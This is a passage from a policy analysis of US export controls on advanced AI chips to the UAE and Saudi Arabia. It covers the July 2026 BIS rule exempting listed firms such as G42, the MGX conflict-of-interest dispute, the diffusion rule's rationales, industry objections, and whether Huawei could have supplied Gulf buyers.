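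Nobody can therefore say how well the vetting would have worked. G42 might have passed, or officials might have argued over approving it for as long as they argued over its licences.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

By the summer of 2026, licensing had slowed again. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of the chips approved in November 2025 had reached G42, which had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Emirati leaders were growing frustrated, and Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf had made construction dangerous.

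On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the column for close partners. Normally A:5 status would also have ended the licence requirement for most chip sales. BIS avoided this by writing the UAE into the chip controls by name, as the Federal Register notice explains. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced chips there, including the weaker ones in 3A090.b, unless the recipient and every end user belong to one of three groups:

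- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Because every end user must qualify, G42 cannot buy chips licence-free and then pass them to an unlisted Emirati company. It can probably still rent out computing power, since BIS has long held that a cloud customer does not receive the chips.

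The government agencies and American companies, but not G42 and Core42, also gained access to a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. It covers many other goods, including some military items, satellites and equipment for the oil and nuclear industries. BIS expected the whole rule to reduce the number of licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

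Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and the rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no formal role. The decision is due within 30 days, a third of the time allowed for an ordinary licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would consider each applicant's track record and ability to comply. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) showed no additions by late August.

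The new list resembles the programme it replaced in one way, because it depends on the company as well as the country. In most other ways it is looser:

| | National status (January 2025) | UAE list (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | About 320,000 H100s per company in 2027 | None |
| Who decides on applicants | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | Commerce, after consulting State and the national security adviser |
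| Yearly outside security audit | Required | Not in the rule |
| Regular reports on chips | Required | Not in the rule |
| Staff vetting | Required | Not in the rule |
| Duration | Until revoked | Until 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no end date for the others |

Just Security warned that the change also removed limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits had been conditions of the export licences. This left a serious gap in July, which BIS partly closed on 19 November 2026, when its remote-access rule began to control large-scale rentals to Chinese companies worldwide. The rule appears to cover the listed operators too, but it does not restore the inspections or customer checks that officials could require in a licence.

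### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that they must reapply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, according to Just Security.

BIS did not define "US company". Registering a holding company in Delaware would be easy but would change little if Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled it. A real sale to American investors would give US authorities more power over the company's management and records, though the data centres and most of the staff would remain in Abu Dhabi.

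Under the legal text, both approvals expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Unlike the explanation, the text does not mention a change of nationality, so G42 would need BIS to act even if it had become American by then. The deadline gives Washington some bargaining power, but less each month, because chips that G42 installs before April will still be there afterwards.

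### Why BIS said it made the change

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military and commercial reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. In the rule, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for wartime help.

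BIS addressed the risk of diversion by calling the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noting that BIS keeps an export control officer there. It published no inspection results or figures on Emirati enforcement to support its assessment. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

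There is a reasonable argument for the government trusting G42 with fewer delays. G42 had given up its Chinese hardware, US intelligence had spent months inside its operations, and no public case had linked it to chip smuggling. An ally under Iranian attack also had strong reasons to stay close to Washington. But this does not explain why BIS dropped audits and reports that would have put almost no burden on the United States and shown whether G42 deserved that trust.

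### The dispute over MGX

The rule's most disputed sentence concerned MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company that is not on the approved list. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE.

MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial and that Trump had made $263 million from the deal. She called the chip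 decision corrupt and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testify.

The promise to MGX may have changed little legally, since applications to supply Emirati companies already carried a presumption of approval. But that presumption had not prevented long delays, and a licensing officer who sees a company named in a published rule will know that senior officials want approval. BIS gave no security reason for singling out MGX.

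In her 5 August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren also made arguments that do not depend on the Trump family's finances. She wrote that every other A:5 country belongs to at least one of the four international export-control groups, while the UAE belongs to none and has not tried to join. She called the UAE a leading transit point for controlled technology illicitly diverted to China and the Middle East. Citing Politico, she wrote that political appointees had overruled career staff who warned that the technology could reach China. She asked for copies of any risk analysis and asked whether the Defense, State and Energy Departments had taken part.

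The four groups coordinate controls on missiles, nuclear materials, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms, so the UAE's absence from them is a good reason for caution about drones and other military items. It is much weaker evidence about whether G42 vets its cloud customers. The reported staff warnings are more relevant to chips, but the memos are not public, so it is hard to judge whether staff had new evidence or were repeating older concerns about G42.

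The financial ties create a serious conflict of interest, whatever the officials' motives, but they do not prove that the administration issued the rule in return for the investment. The UAE's help in the war would have given it a motive even if no money had changed hands, and Just Security wrote only that the family's ties "may also have helped". BIS could have made its decision easier to defend by publishing the security analysis behind it. Without a published analysis, outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the reason was strategic or corrupt, and both are plausible.

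### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia stayed in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, and BIS created no list of approved Saudi buyers and no 30-day route for joining one. Amazon can now send advanced chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one to send them to Riyadh. The diffusion rule would have applied the same 7 per cent limit in both places.

Humain therefore still depends on its November 2025 approval and the conditions attached to it, while G42 can order as many chips as it can pay for until April 2027. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some of Nvidia's latest chips in December 2025.

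Public evidence of ties to China does not explain this gap, since the UAE's record was more worrying than Saudi Arabia's. G42 had done more than any Saudi company to cut its Chinese ties, but BIS did not cite this in its reasons.

Just Security doubts that the United States can go on favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both to ask for similar treatment. On chips, this would make a large difference to Saudi Arabia but matter less to Israel, which is already exempt from the destination licence as a member of Country Group A:6. The UAE's example suggests that Saudi Arabia could gain more from military cooperation and investment in the United States than from tighter checks on who uses its data centres.

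## Reasons beyond China and the dispute over them

Some of the Biden administration's reasons for caution would still have applied to a Gulf data centre that had no Chinese customers and could account for every chip. Officials wanted the largest AI training sites to stay in the United States and allied countries. They worried about the theft of advanced models held abroad and about governments using AI for surveillance, and they treated scarce chips as a way to obtain security promises. Analysts also feared that one foreign state could gain a hold over the supply of AI. Nearly all of these reasons appeared in public around January 2025. BIS had justified the 2023 licence requirement by pointing to China, so they explain the caps and the vetting of operators better than they explain the original rule.

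### Keeping the largest training sites at home

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the first reason in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), where he said the diffusion rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House wrote on the same day that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology".

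The main tool was a set of percentage limits on where approved companies could put their chips, such as the 7 per cent ceiling for any one middle-tier country. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such limits in the EAR, though it compared them with the Commerce Department's efforts to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. Lennart Heim of RAND inferred on ChinaTalk that officials had chosen percentages the industry already met. If so, the limits would have preserved the existing distribution of computing power without moving any of it to the United States.

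Officials said less about why location should matter when an American company runs the site. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the aim as keeping "physical control" of the ability to develop and run the most capable systems. Jimmy Goodrich, the RAND consultant, feared "waking up in 10 years wondering how our AI ended up in a desert" and compared the risk to what had happened in chip manufacturing. The American share of world chip production fell from nearly 40 per cent in 1990 to less than 20 per cent, he said, after Taiwan, South Korea, China and Singapore offered manufacturers billions in incentives.

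The comparison between chip factories and data centres is only partly convincing. A chip factory depends on manufacturing skills that take many years to rebuild, whereas a data centre holds chips that its owner bought and will replace within a few years. A country that lost its lead in data centres could recover it with the next generation of chips, if it had enough electricity.

Electricity was also the weak point of the American plan. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the same podcast that the West was so short of data-centre space that it could not have housed many of the chips kept out of other countries. The administration paired the rule with an executive order meant to speed up construction of data centres and power plants, and Carnegie thought the rule made sense only if such reforms succeeded.

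### Why the Gulf was the main test

Limits on where companies can build matter only if they want to build elsewhere. War on the Rocks attributes their interest in the Gulf to cheap energy, sovereign wealth funds willing to spend heavily, and governments in a hurry to add AI capacity. A one-gigawatt cluster uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. American developers can wait years for permits and grid connections, while a Gulf ruler can assign land, power and money to a project by decree.

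Few other countries could offer all three. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis from mid-2025, contrasts the Gulf states with Brazil, India and Mexico, which lack both the wealth funds and the authoritarian political systems that let Gulf states put AI first. Goodrich said American technology executives kept visiting Gulf conferences because of the region's "enormous cash reserves", since its population was too small to explain their interest.

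The plans announced after the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Just Security, the campus could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, while the world's largest AI cluster at the time had 200,000 high-end chips. An unnamed administration official indicated that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE, the outcome Sullivan had wanted to prevent.

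Two details make the campus look less alarming. According to press reports that Just Security cites, the UAE would receive up to 500,000 chips a year. Only a fifth would go to G42, and the rest would go to American companies operating there. By November 2026, Hancock (2026) was describing the finished campus as the largest outside the United States, a lower ranking than the official gave it.

Just Security also warned that companies able to build in the Gulf would put less effort into changing permitting rules at home. It suggested requiring the big cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or releasing later batches of Gulf chips only as American construction kept pace. The diffusion rule had included the first measure.

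### Leverage over supply

Officials said almost nothing in public about the risk of a Gulf government using data centres to put pressure on Washington, and analysts have mostly inferred this concern from the rule's design. The 7 per cent ceiling would have kept any one middle-tier country from hosting much of an American company's capacity. The rule, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also required approved operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips".

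Just Security describes how a Gulf government might freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to take control of the chips if it decided that Washington had broken a deal or that AI had become too important to leave in foreign hands. The effect on an American developer would depend heavily on how much of its computing power was at risk. It could survive losing 7 per cent in Abu Dhabi, but with 40 per cent there it would have to take the host government's wishes seriously on almost everything.

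Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026 showed that an outside enemy could interrupt supply even if the host country stayed loyal. The attacks are better evidence for spreading capacity across countries than anything officials published when they wrote the rule.

### Models held abroad

BIS was explicitly concerned about the theft of model weights, whichever country the thief came from. It said it would impose security conditions to protect stored models, and its announcement referred to "malicious actors" in general, including people who might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. Heim used the example of an American model running on a cluster in Saudi Arabia. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS considered weights a greater evasion risk than chips because a copy can be sent anywhere in the world instantly.

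BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for sending controlled model weights to companies based outside the United States and the 18 allies, but American companies could still host their own models in the Gulf.

This protection was narrow. Carnegie noted that no existing model met the rule's threshold in January 2025, so BIS was preparing for future ones. The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best openly published model, so the weights control could protect only whatever lead the best closed models had over the best open ones. Harithas (2025), in a paper for CSIS, argued that the control gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open models, and that China was using DeepSeek to present itself as the patron of such models.

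The security standards for storing the most powerful closed models were also due to apply in allied countries. Theft of a model's weights from a data centre in Germany would do as much harm as theft from one in Abu Dhabi. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to require strong security from every host, but not to limit how many chips a well-guarded Gulf site may have.

### Surveillance and repression

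The White House listed mass surveillance among the harms that advanced AI could support, and said that "countries of concern" were already using AI, some of it American, in this way. To address this, the rule required approved operators to have a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so, and to make sure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. BIS could also name particular military or intelligence bodies that an operator must not serve.

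None of these statements named the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so applying them to the Gulf is an inference. The inference is reasonable, given the reported Emirati use of ToTok for spying and the earlier surveillance work of G42's chief executive. But Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president of the software and cloud company Oracle, fairly criticized the published evidence in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), pointing out that neither of the two government threat assessments BIS relied on mentioned Saudi Arabia or the UAE in connection with AI.

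Limits on chip numbers do little to prevent abusive surveillance, because a security service needs far fewer chips to run a finished surveillance system than a developer needs to train a frontier model. The national caps were far higher than a security service would need, and the certificate for small orders contained no separate promise about human rights. The operator conditions addressed the problem more directly, but even after counting the servers, an inspector cannot easily tell whether a police ministry is using them to plan patrols or to track dissidents.

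### Chips in return for promises

BIS said that companies and countries willing to accept its safety and security terms would get access to advanced models and large clusters. Carnegie described the rule as an attempt to "enshrine and formalize" the use of AI exports as leverage. The rule was modeled on the bargain with G42, which had taken months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials wanted standard terms they could offer many buyers, with American cloud companies controlling access.

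Goujon and colleagues inferred a longer-term aim of making other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. Heim compared the result to the international banking system, in which customers get access on demand but Washington can cut them off.

This reason depends more on China than the others do. Most of what officials asked of G42 concerned Huawei and Chinese customers. If China had not been a concern, officials could still have asked for secure storage of models or limits on surveillance, but they would have had much less to bargain for.

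American officials wanted leverage over data centres in the Gulf, while their own analysts worried that Gulf states could gain similar leverage over those in the United States. Carnegie warned that other countries might see the American terms as "the coercive imposition of U.S. values".

### What Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft said

Nvidia made the broadest objection. Ned Finkle, its vice-president of government affairs, wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". He said they would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Heim replied on ChinaTalk that the middle-tier controls were aimed at data-centre chips and that "any gamer in Saudi Arabia" would be fine. Finkle did not mention the Gulf or discuss what should happen if a foreign state wanted a cluster larger than any in America.

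Oracle had begun its campaign before BIS published the rule. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, published in December, Oracle's Glueck (2024) called the proposal the worst government technology idea in history and said it guaranteed that the United States would "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China". In January he wrote that it would "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent".

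The 80 per cent figure is hard to believe. Most AI computing power was already in the United States, as Carnegie noted, and American companies could still have sold large quantities to the middle tier. Goodrich noted that the newest supercomputer the United States uses to model nuclear weapons has 44,000 AI processors, and that the cap would have let any middle-tier country build one of that size.

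Glueck accepted that the United States must control frontier model development abroad. His more careful argument was that regulators should find the few enormous data centres that could train frontier models, learn who controls them and who their customers are, and leave ordinary cloud services alone. Under that approach, the Abu Dhabi campus would be among the first sites to regulate. Oracle later joined G42, Nvidia and OpenAI in building the first phase of the campus.

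In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the rule's security standards for data centres but wanted its numerical limits removed. He listed the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the "friends" whom Washington was relegating to a "second tier", alongside Switzerland, Poland, Israel and others. He argued that customers in these countries would doubt that they could buy enough computing power in future and would look elsewhere, making the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

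Smith was right that customers plan years ahead, so a limit can deter them long before they reach it. But the rule's limits would not have constrained Microsoft itself for some time. He wrote that more than half of the $80 billion it was spending on AI infrastructure that year would go to American sites, in line with the rule's 50 per cent requirement. The White House expected the 7 per cent ceiling to allow companies hundreds of thousands of chips in a single country. Microsoft's computing power in the UAE under Biden-era licences was equal to about 6,800 H100s.

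All three companies had money at stake, and so did some of the rule's supporters. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* called the framework "unabashedly nationalistic" and said it favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies. This advantage makes Microsoft's opposition to the limits somewhat more credible, though Microsoft wanted to keep standards that smaller rivals would have struggled to meet. The AI developer Anthropic backed the framework in a submission to the government as an opportunity to "solidify and grow" America's lead. Anthropic competes with foreign developers who would have had less computing power under the rule.

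### The Gulf and Trump administration arguments

Gulf officials presented themselves as willing partners. The UAE ambassador spoke about Emirati investment in the United States, and Alat's chief executive offered to leave China.

Defenders of the controls doubt how long such partnerships will last. Goodrich described the Gulf states as friendly with Russia and China as well as the United States. Just Security noted that much of the money they had promised to American projects came from selling oil to China. The UAE also reportedly wants to own its computing power, so it may not always be content to host other people's chips.

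Gulf laboratories have a practical reason, unrelated to geopolitics, to own their servers. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, cited a theory that DeepSeek trained its models so efficiently partly because its parent company had run its own servers for 15 years. A Gulf laboratory that only rents from Microsoft might never learn to train models as efficiently.

Trump officials centred their case on Huawei. Just Security reports that the administration partly justified the May 2025 deals by arguing that China would sell AI chips to the Middle East if the United States did not. Within the administration, officials closest to the technology industry thought China was nearly ready to offer an alternative, while China hawks distrusted the speed of the deals and their apparently light conditions.

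Harithas worried that middle-tier countries might start "de-risking" from Washington, as Western governments had done from Beijing, and drift away over several years without rebelling openly. Because such a shift would be gradual, a lack of large Huawei orders in 2025 does not rule it out.

### Could Huawei have filled the orders?

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes many of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Just Security collected public estimates of output in mid-2025. The table compares those estimates with what Gulf buyers received, were cleared to buy or said they wanted.

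| Chips | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, made by SMIC in 2024 | About 200,000 | Estimate |
| Huawei Ascend, made by SMIC in 2025 | About 400,000 | Mid-2025 projection |
| Huawei Ascend for Malaysia | 3,000 | Plan announced in May 2025 |
| Nvidia superchips for KAUST | 2,800 | In KAUST's hands by October 2025 |
| First Nvidia order for Saudi Arabia under the May 2025 deals | 18,000 | Announced |
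| Nvidia GB300s for G42 and Humain | 35,000 each | Approved in November 2025 |
| Nvidia chips for the UAE | 500,000 a year | Reported framework, May 2025 |
| Nvidia chips for Humain | 600,000 | Plan announced in November 2025 |

Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia at the scale of the 2025 plans. All the Huawei chips SMIC was projected to make that year would not have filled one year of the UAE's reported allowance, and each was less advanced than Nvidia's latest. Just Security expected output to fall short of demand even within China. The smuggling estimates support this. CNAS's central estimate is that about 140,000 foreign AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and Chinese buyers would hardly have paid brokers for them if Huawei could have met the demand.

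It is harder to say whether China could have filled the smaller orders of the Biden years. If one Huawei chip did a third of the work of an H100, matching Microsoft's 6,800 H100-equivalents in the UAE would have taken about 20,400 chips, or a tenth of the 2024 output. Beijing could have spared that many for a showcase project if it had wanted one badly enough. Goodrich warned that China might export a few chips to prominent projects so that it could claim the American rule was failing.

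There is little sign that it did so in the Gulf. Goodrich said in January 2025 that nobody had found a data centre outside China with Chinese-made chips equal to even 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI models, which recorded the hardware for 260 of them, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips.

Software made switching to Huawei harder. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a buyer who switched would have had to rework its systems for Huawei's platform, MindSpore. Goodrich doubted that many companies outside the United States and China had the skills to do this. He thought buyers who wanted to avoid licensing were more likely to choose Nvidia's H20, a weaker American chip that suits inference and was then available without a licence in most of the world.

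Gulf buyers' behaviour also suggests that they lacked a good Chinese alternative to Nvidia. G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, and KAUST waited almost two years for its own. In November 2026 Hancock still described the two countries' AI ambitions as strongly tied to Nvidia. Buyers with a good Chinese alternative would probably have used it, or at least made more convincing threats to do so.

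This evidence is limited because the buyers who waited had reason to expect a licence eventually, and nobody knows what they would have done if a cap had shut them out until 2028. Huawei could also win business in networks and ordinary cloud services, where it already had Gulf customers. The production figures are from mid-2025, so they don't show how much Huawei could export by late 2026. Still, on what was known at the time, the Biden officials who thought they had time to bargain were right for 2024 and 2025, because the predicted quick switch to China did not happen.

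### Where the two sides part

The dispute over Huawei is largely about timing. In January 2025, Carnegie thought American leverage was substantial but expected it to erode as China learned to make advanced chips in volume. Heim said the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume the existing gap would last. Glueck could accept all of this and still conclude that American companies should sell as much as possible before the gap closed. By June 2026, Glueck was using a similar argument against the Remote Access Security Act in *How we win* (2026), saying the act would put the United States on a path to second place in AI.

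Both camps therefore want to tie other countries to American technology while China is short of chips. Industry expects sales alone to achieve this, because customers who build on CUDA will find it hard to leave. The rule's designers wanted signed commitments before any sales. Goodrich added that either plan depends on keeping chip-making equipment away from China, since Huawei's shortage would otherwise end sooner.

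They also differ over what promises are worth, and here the answer depends on the promise. Officials can check fairly well that chips have stayed put. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away:

(5 ÷ 2) × 200 = 500

The diffusion rule invited operators to use this method, and a chip that passed such a test could not be in China. Repeating the check matters, however. Goodrich described reports that the owners of one data centre packed up the hardware and shipped it out after a single Nvidia inspection.

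Auditors can also test how well a site protects model weights. It is much harder for them to see what customers do with a model, and no inspection can rule out a government seizing the data centre years later. Just Security wrote in 2025 that it was unclear what information Washington would receive about the Gulf sites or what penalties it could impose. It mentions a proposal for a "data embassy", which would place data stored in the Gulf under American jurisdiction. That would settle which country's courts had authority, but local police would still control physical access to the site.

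The hardest disagreement to resolve with evidence is whether hosting data centres gives a country power. War on the Rocks treats American-backed data centres in the Gulf as an extension of US influence that is taking over part of the role of military bases. On this view, the operator holds the power because it can lock out users and withhold new chips. A government that seized a cluster would own hardware that lost value every year and that it could not replace.

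People who fear offshoring put more weight on the host country's physical control of the data centres. Their case is strongest for frontier training. Goodrich himself said that a country like Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI across its economy than on building its own data centres, and Heim noted that foreign users could still rent computing power for almost anything except training a very large model. A seized cluster is an expensive commercial loss if AI advances slowly, but if a few months' lead in the most capable models could decide a war or a technological race, a captured data centre's four years of useful life would be far too long.

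The Trump administration has in effect sided with industry on this question in the UAE's case. Because its July 2026 exemption has no limit on chips, the listed American companies can now train their largest models in Abu Dhabi.
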